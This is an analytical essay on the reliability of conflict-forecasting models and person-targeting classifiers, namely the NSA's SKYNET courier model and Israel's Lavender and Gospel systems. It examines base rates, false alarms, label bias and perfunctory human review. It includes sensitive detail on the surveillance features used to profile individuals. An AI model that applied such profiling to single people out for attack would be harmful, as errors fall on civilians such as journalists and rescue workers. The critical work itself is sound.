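The onset of a conflict is its first month, and continuation is every later month of fighting. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) extended their approach to the whole world and gave enough detail to separate onset from continuation. The model was tested on 2,067 country-months, 286 of them with armed conflict. At a threshold of 50%, it correctly predicted 199 of the 286 and gave 33 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94%. Always predicting peace would have been 86% accurate.

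Four conflicts began during the test period. In the month each one started, the model gave Senegal a 26% chance of conflict, Nigeria 11%, Libya 0.044% and Syria 0.037%. None of these forecasts reached the threshold, so the model's 199 correct predictions did not include the start of any of the four conflicts. The forecast for Libya was still 0.044% in the month after the fighting began there.

If the other conflicts continued without a break, a persistence rule would have missed only the four opening months and caught 282 of the 286. The comparison favours the rule because it predicts only one month ahead, while the Duke forecasts reach up to six. The researchers chose not to test against such a rule because they do not consider it a theory of why rare conflicts begin. That reason makes sense for a study of causes, but a buyer of an early-warning system needs this comparison more than any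 other.

The model gives each country its own baseline risk, estimated from its past. This probably explains the very low figures for Libya and Syria, which had been peaceful for most of the training years. Slow-changing measures such as income and infant mortality don't help much with timing either, since they look nearly the same in the last month of peace as in the years before it. Schrodt argues that news events change at a more useful speed, but a protest that fades and one that turns into a civil war can produce the same records for weeks.

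Onsets are also much rarer than months of conflict. The test period had four onsets in roughly 1,785 country-months without fighting already under way, a base rate of 0.22%. A model that caught 90% of onsets with a false alarm rate of 1% would give about 18 false alarms and fewer than four correct warnings, a precision of 17%.

Ward and colleagues applied the model from an influential 2003 study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin to 2000–2009, when 40 conflicts began in 1,310 country-years. At a probability threshold of 10%, the model correctly predicted 15 onsets and produced 245 false alarms. At 50%, it correctly predicted two and produced no false alarms. This was a harsh test, because Fearon and Laitin had set out to explain civil wars rather than forecast them, but it shows that a factor can be statistically significant and still do little to predict conflict.

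In 2011, *Wired* magazine criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring. Predictive Heuristics answers that the project covered only Asia at the time, which is a fair defence of the original system. The later worldwide model covered Libya and Syria but gave almost no warning of either war.

### The ViEWS competitions

ViEWS forecasts how many people will die in fighting, both for whole countries and for grid cells about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. The forecasts are compared with the best estimate of deaths from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records armed conflicts around the world. An earlier competition asked teams to predict changes in the number of deaths, and they generally performed worse for grid cells than for countries.

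Entrants in the 2023/24 competition had to give a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) explains that severe tension can last a long time before it turns violent, so the best single guess for a tense country is often zero. A decision-maker who sees only that guess can't tell whether there is a small chance of a massacre.

A standard score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

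score = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

Here *y* is the actual number of deaths, and *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose one team predicts zero deaths with certainty, and another gives a 90% chance of zero and a 10% chance of 100. In a month with no deaths, the first team scores 0 and the second scores 1. In a month with 100 deaths, the first scores 100 and the second 81. If the true chance of 100 deaths is 10%, the second team has the better average, 9 against 10, although it does slightly worse in nine months out of ten.

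According to PRIO, thirteen teams entered 23 models. They submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers stored them for scoring against events from July 2024 to June 2025 (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024). This prevents second-order over-fitting, because nobody could adjust a model to outcomes that had not happened yet. Hegre and colleagues (2025) also set benchmark models for the entries to beat, a kind of comparison the Duke team had avoided.

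*The geometry of conflict* (April 2026) suggests that persistence remains a problem. It examines the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 and finds that the ViEWS forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, and a rival model called ShapeFinder predicted that many in eight. Only seven cells passed that level, so at most 37% of the cells ViEWS selected could have been correct. But the comparison covers one border over six months and comes from a paper that presents ShapeFinder, and the totals do not show whether ShapeFinder's eight cells included those seven.

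### Use in strategic warning

Strategic warning means telling leaders about a major threat early enough for them to respond. The scores support a modest role for these models in strategic warning, ranking countries by risk and helping an intelligence service decide where to send its analysts. The evidence that they can predict a new war is much weaker. *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that analysts using ICEWS warned of a possible political crisis in Paraguay three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. The case is encouraging, but judging it would require knowing how many similar warnings were not followed by a crisis.

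Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They wrote the report for both a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Some of the experts they interviewed doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict breaks out. Wars and coups are hard to predict because they are rare and can depend on one person's decision, such as that of the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan and colleagues also question how useful forecasts are to policymakers, few of whom need software to learn that Niger is likely to be less stable than Denmark.

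One proposal is to use AI to track the conditions that make conflict more likely and, after a shock, to work out quickly what might follow. Language models could help by drafting scenarios. The American and British governments would first collect consistent data on tens of thousands of conflicts and periods of instability, including what leaders believe and what calms a crisis. Next they would run several models side by side, retrain and reweight them continually, and give the results to analysts as one source among others. Finally, they would build a single simulation that uses some synthetic data and run it thousands of times.

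The first two stages address weaknesses that the ICEWS tests exposed, but most existing collections hold only dozens or hundreds of cases. The simulation is harder to defend because it would depend on its designers' beliefs, as any simulated uprising does.

### Why the scores do not apply to individual targets

A 90% risk of conflict in a country means that fighting is likely somewhere in it, not that any particular resident is 90% likely to be a fighter. Forecasts for grid cells are also too coarse to identify individual targets. A cell covers about 3,000 square kilometres at the equator, so even a correct forecast of ten deaths there doesn't show which buildings a commander could lawfully attack.

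False alarms also do far more harm in targeting. An intelligence service using the hypothetical onset model above might spend a week examining each of the 18 false alarms and still consider the system worthwhile. If software with the same 17% precision chose people to attack, five of every six people it chose would be the wrong targets.

Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) describes American forecasting systems that range from predicting civil unrest to giving commanders possible courses of action during a conflict. An AUC of 0.95 for forecasts about countries does not show how often a model would be wrong about individual people, so testers would have to measure that separately.

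## SKYNET and the search for couriers in phone records

In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, measured error rates for a model of individual people. They were searching the phone records of about 55 million mobile users in Pakistan for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA's 20-slide presentation *SKYNET* (2012) gives their results. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them with an article about a journalist whom the model had ranked highly.

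Couriers mattered because leaders in hiding relied on them. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan partly by using calling patterns to track one of his couriers.

### Describing people by their phone use

The NSA analysts worked from metadata, which record which numbers were in contact, when they called and roughly where the phone was, but not what anyone said. They counted "selectors", identifiers such as a phone number or a SIM card's code. One person can have several SIM cards and a family can share one phone, so 55 million selectors are not exactly 55 million people. For simplicity, the arithmetic here treats each selector as one person.

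The analysts calculated 80 features for each user from the metadata. One was the average number of incoming calls a day. Another was the number of different phone cells a handset connected to, a rough measure of travel. The known couriers travelled more than typical users.

A companion presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), gives a longer list of signs. The travel signs include overnight trips, visits to airports and repeated journeys on particular days of the week. The phone signs include receiving calls but making none, often switching the phone off, and frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets. One slide shows a courier's weekly route from Waziristan, on the Afghan border, as "the targets" had described it. The analysts turned such accounts into database queries, such as who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back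 in the past month.

For the courier experiment, the analysts deliberately ignored whether a user had ever been in contact with a known courier, and searched for people who used their phones in ways similar to known couriers. This method could find a courier whose contacts were all unknown to the NSA, but it could also give a high score to someone with no link to al-Qaeda.

### From an average courier to a random forest

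The analysts first averaged the features of the known couriers to get a typical courier, called a centroid, and scored every other user by how close they were to it. In early trials the error rate was 10–20% at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. The method did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with people seen in Pakistan who had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan, and whose phones did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. The earlier comparison group presumably included people who were easier to distinguish from couriers. A false alarm rate therefore depends on which non-targets the testers choose.

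They then switched to a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions. In an invented example, the first question is whether a phone connected to more than 40 cells in a week, and if it did, the next is whether it made fewer than three calls a day. The training program chooses the questions that best separate the labelled couriers from everyone else. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples and considers a random selection of features at each question, so the trees make different mistakes. A user's score is the share of trees that classify the user as a courier.

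A random forest can pick out combinations of features that a centroid misses. Many people travel a lot and many make few calls, but fewer do both. However, the program had only a handful of couriers to learn from, and with 80 features to choose from, some combinations will fit so few people by coincidence.

### Testing on seven known couriers

The NSA had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM codes for known couriers, though the slides do not establish that these were seven different people. The analysts held out one pair, trained the random forest on the other six and on random Pakistani users, and then checked how highly it scored the held-out pair. They repeated this for each pair. They used 100,000 random users and assumed that none was a courier.

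That assumption is fairly safe. If Pakistan had 100 couriers among 55 million users, a random sample of 100,000 would include any couriers less than a fifth of the time, so mislabelled couriers would hardly affect the measured false alarm rate.

The table gives the NSA's results. Every false alarm rate is for a threshold at which the method missed half the couriers.

| Method and training examples | False alarm rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Users already under surveillance in top 500 | In top 100 |
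|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid of known couriers, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Centroid of known couriers, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers plus numbers from reports, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

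The 0.008% figure is the most favourable to the program, and it applies only under the conditions in the last row. To get more training examples, the analysts searched Anchory, a collection of intelligence reports, for the word "courier" and the code S2I11. They took the mobile numbers from the matching reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides do not show how many they added.

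These extra examples are much weaker than confirmed couriers. A report containing the word "courier" might include the number of a courier's brother, or of someone an analyst had considered and ruled out. The analysts also kept only numbers with interesting travel, so the training data reflected their own idea of how a courier moves. It isn't clear whether the 50% miss rate was still measured on the original seven pairs or on a larger group that includes the new numbers. If the new numbers were included, the test partly measured whether the forest could find people whom analysts had selected for travelling like couriers.

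The mean reciprocal rank worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when these examples were added. This measure is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, so a courier in first place contributes 1 and one in hundredth place contributes 0.01. If the average covers the seven pairs, a value of 1/9.9 means that no courier came first and that the best placed came between second and ninth. The closing slide lists the 0.008% false alarm rate beside a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, although no single version of the model achieved both.

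Seven examples are also too few to measure a miss rate. With seven couriers, the miss rate can only change in steps of about 14 percentage points, so a figure of exactly 50% must be interpolated between three misses and four. If the forest found four of the seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from 18% to 90%, even if the seven were independent cases and the analysts had fixed the threshold beforehand. The threshold depends largely on the score of the middle-ranked courier, so replacing that one person could greatly change the false alarm rate.

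The false alarm rates also depend on small counts. In a sample of 100,000 people, 0.18% is 180 people and 0.008% is eight.

The slides also include no back-test. Holding out one courier at a time tests whether that courier resembles the other six, apparently over the same period, but not whether couriers would behave the same way a year later. People who keep swapping SIM cards to avoid surveillance are likely to change other habits too.

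### False alarms among 55 million users

Applied to 55 million users, the two false alarm rates give

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 false alarms

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 false alarms

The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were. Suppose there were 100. This number is invented, but some number is necessary to calculate the precision. At a 50% miss rate the model finds 50 of them, and dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

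50 / (50 + 4,400) ≈ 1.1%

At the 0.18% rate, the precision is about 0.05%, or one courier for every 1,981 people flagged. With 1,000 couriers instead of 100, the better model's precision would be 10%. Half its flags would be correct only if there were about 8,800 couriers.

The 0.008% rate is also uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms. With a count that small, chance alone means the true number of false alarms nationwide could be anywhere from roughly 1,900 to 8,700.

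The same 1.1% looks better if the model is used to sort leads. Under the invented figure, a flagged user has a one in 89 chance of being a courier, compared with one in 550,000 for a random user. An analyst with time to examine 89 people could reasonably expect to find a courier among flagged users, but would almost certainly find none by picking people at random.

The NSA's analysts looked mainly at the top 500 people rather than at everyone above the threshold. That would help, but even if all 50 of the couriers found were among the top 500, nine out of ten people on that shorter list would not be couriers.

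### What the top 500 could confirm

The analysts ran the forest on all 55 million users and counted how many of the top 500 the NSA had already "tasked", meaning put under surveillance. They found 21, compared with the 0.64 expected from random selection. They described this as "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the laboratory.

The result is evidence that the ranking was not random, but it does not measure how well the model found couriers. The 0.64 expected by chance implies that the NSA was already monitoring about 70,000 of these users, far more than any plausible number of couriers. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included supposed members of the Taliban and of Pakistan's intelligence service, as well as someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 users might have been undiscovered couriers or false alarms, and the slides give no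 results from investigating them.

A much simpler rule might also have found many of the 21. It could have listed the most frequent travellers between the places that interest American intelligence, since people under surveillance in Pakistan may travel those routes more than average. The analysts compared the forest with random selection, not with such a list. They also did not report whether they removed their training examples before counting, although numbers taken from the agency's own reports were especially likely to be under surveillance already.

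### Ahmad Zaidan and other people who travel like couriers

The slide lists the highest scorer among users who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB" (presumably "probably") Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. He was the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster. The slide gives his employer, but also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and includes a number from the American government's database of suspected terrorists.

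Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either group, and that interviewing important people in the region was a normal part of his work. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had known Zaidan for more than ten years and had himself interviewed bin Laden in 1997, pointed out that any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect by that standard. Files from bin Laden's house indicated that al-Qaeda members felt comfortable dealing with Zaidan as a journalist. The Committee to Protect Journalists noted that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview militants (CPJ 2015).

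The model may have measured his behaviour accurately. But a reporter and a courier can travel to the same cities to meet the same people, so analysts can't tell them apart from travel records alone. Better location data would add detail about his journeys but not show why he made them.

The test with 100,000 random users was also very unlikely to reveal this kind of error. Suppose 500 people in Pakistan often travel to meet militants as reporters, aid workers or mediators. A random sample of 100,000 users would include about one of them. The forest could flag all 500, and the measured false alarm rate would rise by only about 0.001 percentage points. Most people in the population behave nothing like a courier, so the average rate can be tiny even if the model wrongly flags almost every journalist who covers al-Qaeda. To detect such errors, the NSA would have needed to collect examples of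 these people and test the model on them separately.

The government suspected Zaidan before SKYNET ranked him. His watch-list number indicates that it already had a file on him, and emptywheel, a national security blog, describes the model as having re-identified someone whom the government was already targeting. This makes the ranking a poor test of the model. The result was a success if his label was right and a false alarm if he was only a journalist, but the slides contain no evidence for the label. Counting him as a success because he was on a watch list only checks the model against an earlier suspicion, which may have come from the same contacts and travel.

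### Patrick Ball's criticism of the data

The slides drew wider attention in 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to assess them. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objections. There were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model, and if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing, its assessment of the model's fit was worthless. Ball later told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

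The NSA partly avoided the problem of testing the random forest on records used to build it, because its analysts held out each courier's record from training before scoring that courier. But if two of the seven pairs belonged to one person, holding out one would have left a close copy in the training data.

Ball's objection may be stronger for the 100,000 random users. The slides do not make clear whether the NSA measured the false alarm rate on the same users it had used to train the forest. If it did, the rate among the rest of the 55 million could be much higher than 0.18%, because a large enough forest can come close to memorising its training examples and would then give low scores to people already labelled innocent in training. The NSA could easily have tested this on a separate random sample, since it had data on many other ordinary users.

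The shortage of known couriers was harder to fix. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at ProtectWise, agreed that such a small training set could make the results look too good. Adding more random users would have given a better estimate of false alarms, but it could not have shown what an unknown courier looks like. A courier careful enough to carry no phone would not be in the data.

### Whether anyone died because of the model

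In 2016, news coverage inferred a possible death toll from SKYNET's error rates. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported that the method might have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis, and repeated Ars Technica's suggestion that the program could help choose drone targets. It also acknowledged that SKYNET's purpose was unclear and might have been limited to surveillance.

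Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, objected to this coverage. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, he questioned whether, and how, anyone used SKYNET's output to decide whom to attack. The slides support his caution, since they describe an experiment in ranking users, with results labelled preliminary and much work still to be done. The companion presentation lists courier models as one tool among several and includes a "human in the loop", an analyst who evaluates travel reports and decides which deserve attention. The analyst has no stated role in approving attacks.

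The death toll also makes it implausible that SKYNET's scores triggered strikes automatically. Popular Science put the deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 false alarms that the higher error rate implies, so the government clearly wasn't attacking everyone such a threshold would flag. A high score could still have led to surveillance that contributed to a strike.

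That possibility should be taken seriously. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The Intercept reported that other leaked documents showed that phone tracking and metadata analysis helped identify drone targets. The NSA declined to answer the outlet's detailed questions about SKYNET. But Hayden was speaking about the use of metadata in general, which includes tracking the phone of a man whom several sources have already identified. His remark is not evidence that this model's ranking led to any particular death.

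A lawsuit also failed to establish how the government used the model's results. Zaidan sued the American government, claiming that SKYNET had put him on the government's kill list. In 2018 a federal judge rejected his claim for lack of standing, because he had shown no link between being on SKYNET's list and being on the kill list. The judge allowed the claim of his co-plaintiff, an American journalist who had survived several air strikes in Syria, to continue. A court later dismissed it after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, according to Ahl, in *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist's Drone Lawsuit*.

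Just Security considers it most likely that analysts used metadata as one of several sources, and argues that doubt enters the decision at several stages. Belonging to a suspect network does not make someone a lawful target under the law of war, so even after a correct match, commanders would still have needed evidence of what the person did. Emptywheel argues that the government did not properly account for the unidentified men killed in drone strikes. If nobody established who those men were, analysts lacked the ground truth needed to find out how often their information had been wrong.

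Ball and Robbins mostly address different questions. Using the model only to rank leads would make low precision easier to tolerate, but it would not make the measured error rates more reliable. A false lead can still harm a reporter whose sources need to stay secret.

The public evidence about SKYNET is old. Popular Science noted in 2016 that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had refined the model, abandoned it or used it more widely since the slides were made. The slides also don't show whether the agency trained any successor on more than a handful of couriers, or tested one on people who travel like couriers but aren't.

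## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Like SKYNET, an Israeli military system called Lavender scored people by how closely they resembled known members of armed groups, but intelligence officers who worked with Lavender have linked it directly to air strikes. They say the military used it in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when militants led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel. A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings to attack.

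The main account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The AI Incident Database (2024), which archives reports of harm linked to AI, holds a copy of the article. Human Rights Watch (2024) independently analyzed the military's tools using official statements, press reports, interviews and files that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. It could not document when or where the military used the tools. No outside test of Lavender or the Gospel is public.

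### The Gospel and the demand for targets

The military confirmed the Gospel's purpose in a statement of 2 November 2023, quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which described automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said a new AI-based targeting division had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021. Before that, the military had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza.

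The Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it attacked at most 122 a day. These totals do not show how many targets came from the Gospel.

Seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence supplied most of the other details. They told +972 Magazine that the Gospel recommended private homes where suspected militants lived, and that a person briefly reviewed each target. One who had worked in the targeting division said the military judged staff by how many targets they produced.

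The sources also described "power targets", high-rises and public buildings that the military attacked partly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One former official said that every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas, so an analyst who wanted to justify attacking a high-rise could always find one. If any connection counts as correct, a system that picks buildings at random will score close to 100%, but the score would not show whether a building had enough military value to attack lawfully.

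Little is known about how the Gospel works. Human Rights Watch infers that it probably uses the same machine-learning method as Lavender. In an early assessment, RUSI, a British defence research institute, doubted that the military would use AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the first reports implied.

The pressure for more targets came from the top of the government, according to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, retold in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the military did not have 5,000 approved targets.

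### How Lavender scored people

In earlier wars, the military bombed only senior commanders at home, and officers first built an individual case for each one. Abraham's sources said that after 7 October the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank. Officers could not build tens of thousands of cases by hand, so they began to rely on Lavender, which they had previously used only as an aid.

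Lavender's training began with the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Human Rights Watch found a description of the likely method, positive-unlabelled learning, in a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In this method, known members are labelled and everyone else is unlabelled. Most unlabelled people are civilians, but some are unidentified members. The program learns what distinguishes the labelled people from the rest.

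If the labelled members are a random sample of all members, and *c* is the share of members who have a label, then for people with any given set of features

share who are members = share who are labelled / *c*

Suppose the military has labelled 6,000 of 30,000 members, so *c* is 0.2. If 10% of the people with a certain calling pattern are labelled, then 50% of the people with that pattern are members.

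The formula fails if the labelled members differ from the unlabelled ones. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The labelled examples therefore probably over-represented senior members, but most of the people Lavender marked were junior.

Lavender's features came from mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, suggests they may have included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Sariel does not name Lavender, so its features may have been different.

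The war changed what some of these signs meant, a problem known as concept drift. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes, so a recent change of address no longer distinguished a fighter in hiding from a family that had fled the bombing. The military has not disclosed whether it retrained the model to account for this change.

Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. A score of 80 means an 80% chance of membership only if about 80% of people with that score are members. Testers would have to check whether this is true. Officers chose the threshold above which a person became a potential target. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", then alerted them when a marked person entered a family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function.

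### Civil defence workers in the training data

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He did not say how many, and his account is the only evidence for the claim.

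Even a modest share could matter. Suppose one in five people with the label "fighter" is really a civil defence worker. Suppose also that 90% of civil defence workers make bursts of calls to strangers after an explosion, compared with 2% of everyone else, including fighters. With correct labels this pattern would be useless for finding fighters, because it is equally common among fighters and other residents. With the wrong labels, the share of supposed fighters who show it is

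0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 90% = 19.6%

The program would treat the pattern as almost ten times more common among fighters than in the general population. It would then raise the scores of other people who make such calls, perhaps nurses, ambulance drivers and reporters. According to the source, training Lavender on civilian communication habits likewise made it more likely to pick out civilians.

Random mislabelling would do less of this kind of damage, because the mislabelled people would have little in common and the program would mostly become worse at recognising fighters. Civil defence workers share a job and a way of using their phones, so mislabelling them gives the program a consistent pattern to learn. A test that used the same labels would hide the problem by counting as a success every civil defence worker whom Lavender flagged.

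### What the 90% check measured

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found the system 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

The sample contained only people whom Lavender had selected, so the 90% measures precision, and the miss rate is unknown. The sample size is a fairly minor problem. If the staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 86% to 93%.

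How the reviewers decided that someone was affiliated matters more. They worked for the organisation that wanted to use the system, and their evidence is not public. They could hardly have questioned several hundred suspects in Gaza in two weeks, so they presumably used intelligence files, which may have contained the same data that Lavender had scored. If so, the check was not independent of the model.

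"Affiliation with Hamas" is also broader than membership of its armed wing, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. Abraham reports the 90% as a measure of affiliation but also writes that the other 10% did not belong to the armed wing. If 90 of every 100 people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas but 15 of those were police officers or civil servants, only 75 would be members of the armed wing.

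### Moving the threshold

B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that their superiors shouted at them to produce more. The table shows how lowering the threshold can affect precision. Its numbers are invented, except for the reported peak of 37,000 people in the last row.

| Threshold | People flagged | Fighters | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
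| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 75% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 20,000 | 17,000 | 54% |

Every row uses the same model. Precision falls as the threshold drops because people with lower scores resemble known fighters less, so each reduction adds a group with a smaller share of fighters. Of the 17,000 people added by the last reduction, 12,000 are not fighters. Anyone who checked several hundred people flagged at a threshold of 90 would learn almost nothing about this added group.

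The attacks also change the list. B. said his unit used up its targets very quickly. If the air force has already struck the 10,000 people with the highest scores, lowering the threshold to 80 produces a list of only the next 10,000. In this example, 6,000 of them are fighters, so the new list's precision is 60%, even though the table gives 75% for everyone above 80.

### Wider definitions and phones that change hands

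According to B., officers also sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then flagged many police officers and civil defence workers. Another source asked whether the term should cover a former member, or someone who helped Hamas without being paid. A broader definition can raise the measured accuracy, since more of the people on the list count as correct.

The military itself states that a lawful target must belong to an organised armed group or participate directly in hostilities. A check of Lavender's output would need to apply that legal standard to each person, whatever definition officers were using at the time.

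The link between a person and a phone could also be wrong. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, whom the military then bombed at home with his family. Another source said Palestinians changed phones constantly during the war. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person in a conflict, and that neither cell-tower data nor a phone's satellite positioning is accurate enough on its own for a precise attack.

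Suppose Lavender identifies the right man 90% of the time, and 2% of phones change hands each week. After ten weeks, 82% of the phones are still with the person in the file. If the two kinds of error are independent, there is a 74% chance that the man holding a given phone is a fighter whom Lavender correctly identified. Rechecking the names alone would still give 90%.

Some of Abraham's sources reported this sort of decay. They said the military could no longer rely as much on its databases and its software for locating people's houses, because most homes had been damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had been displaced.

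Estimates of civilian deaths may also have depended on old data. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but they resembled data that journalists had described in tools for monitoring evacuation and planning operations. Census figures from before the displacement would overstate the population of blocks people had left and understate it where they had taken shelter.

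### The list of 37,000 people

Four of Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. The military denied that any such kill list existed.

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700. This figure illustrates the possible scale of the error, but it is not a count of the people Lavender misidentified, let alone of those the military killed. The sources did not say what threshold applied when staff checked the sample, or whether the same threshold produced the 37,000 names. Marked people were only potential targets, and some were never bombed. When the military bombed someone at home, it often killed relatives and neighbours whom Lavender had not marked.

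Lavender's precision was probably below 90% when the number of people it marked peaked at 37,000. +972 Magazine had reported that Israel estimated there were about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, at most 81% of its flags could have been correct. Some of the others it flagged may have belonged to Islamic Jihad, and the 30,000 was only an estimate. But a real system would also miss some members, which would lower that percentage.

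The officers' accounts also differ on how long the military used the list to choose targets. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two. Others said the military did not approve automatic use of the list until about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names were added to the tracking systems some weeks after that. A death count based on either version could be badly wrong.

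Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), for example, gives Lavender "a 10% identification error margin", as if this were a fixed property of the software. The figure came from a single check of one list, using a definition that officers later changed.

### Approval in seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". For junior suspects, he checked only that the target was a man, often from his voice, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Officers then considered how many civilians the attack might kill.

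At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours. Checking the target's sex could catch an error when the person using the phone was a woman, but not when he was a male civil defence worker or a target's brother. The officers described mistakes of this second kind as common.

Some of them defended the arrangement. One said that verifying each junior militant in a war was not worth an officer's time, and that he accepted the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do affect judgement, but testing this argument requires comparing the system's error rate with that of officers who examined similar cases individually under the same pressure. Nobody has published that comparison.

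### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its answer in a statement, *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*. The table compares it with the officers' account.

| Subject | Anonymous officers | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores residents from 1 to 100 | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| What the list means | Near-automatic approval to attack junior suspects | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack |
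| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is male | Analysts must independently verify each target |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed allowance, at times 15 or 20 for each junior suspect | An individual assessment for each target |

The statement also denies that the military uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture. The speaker described a tool for "finding new terrorists", said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and claimed the tool had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

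Judging Lavender requires knowing where its scores came from and what officers did with them. Israel has called it a database and, as Wood and colleagues report, compared it to a glorified Excel sheet. Neither description rules out its use for choosing targets, since anyone can sort a spreadsheet by a column of scores and attack the people at the top.

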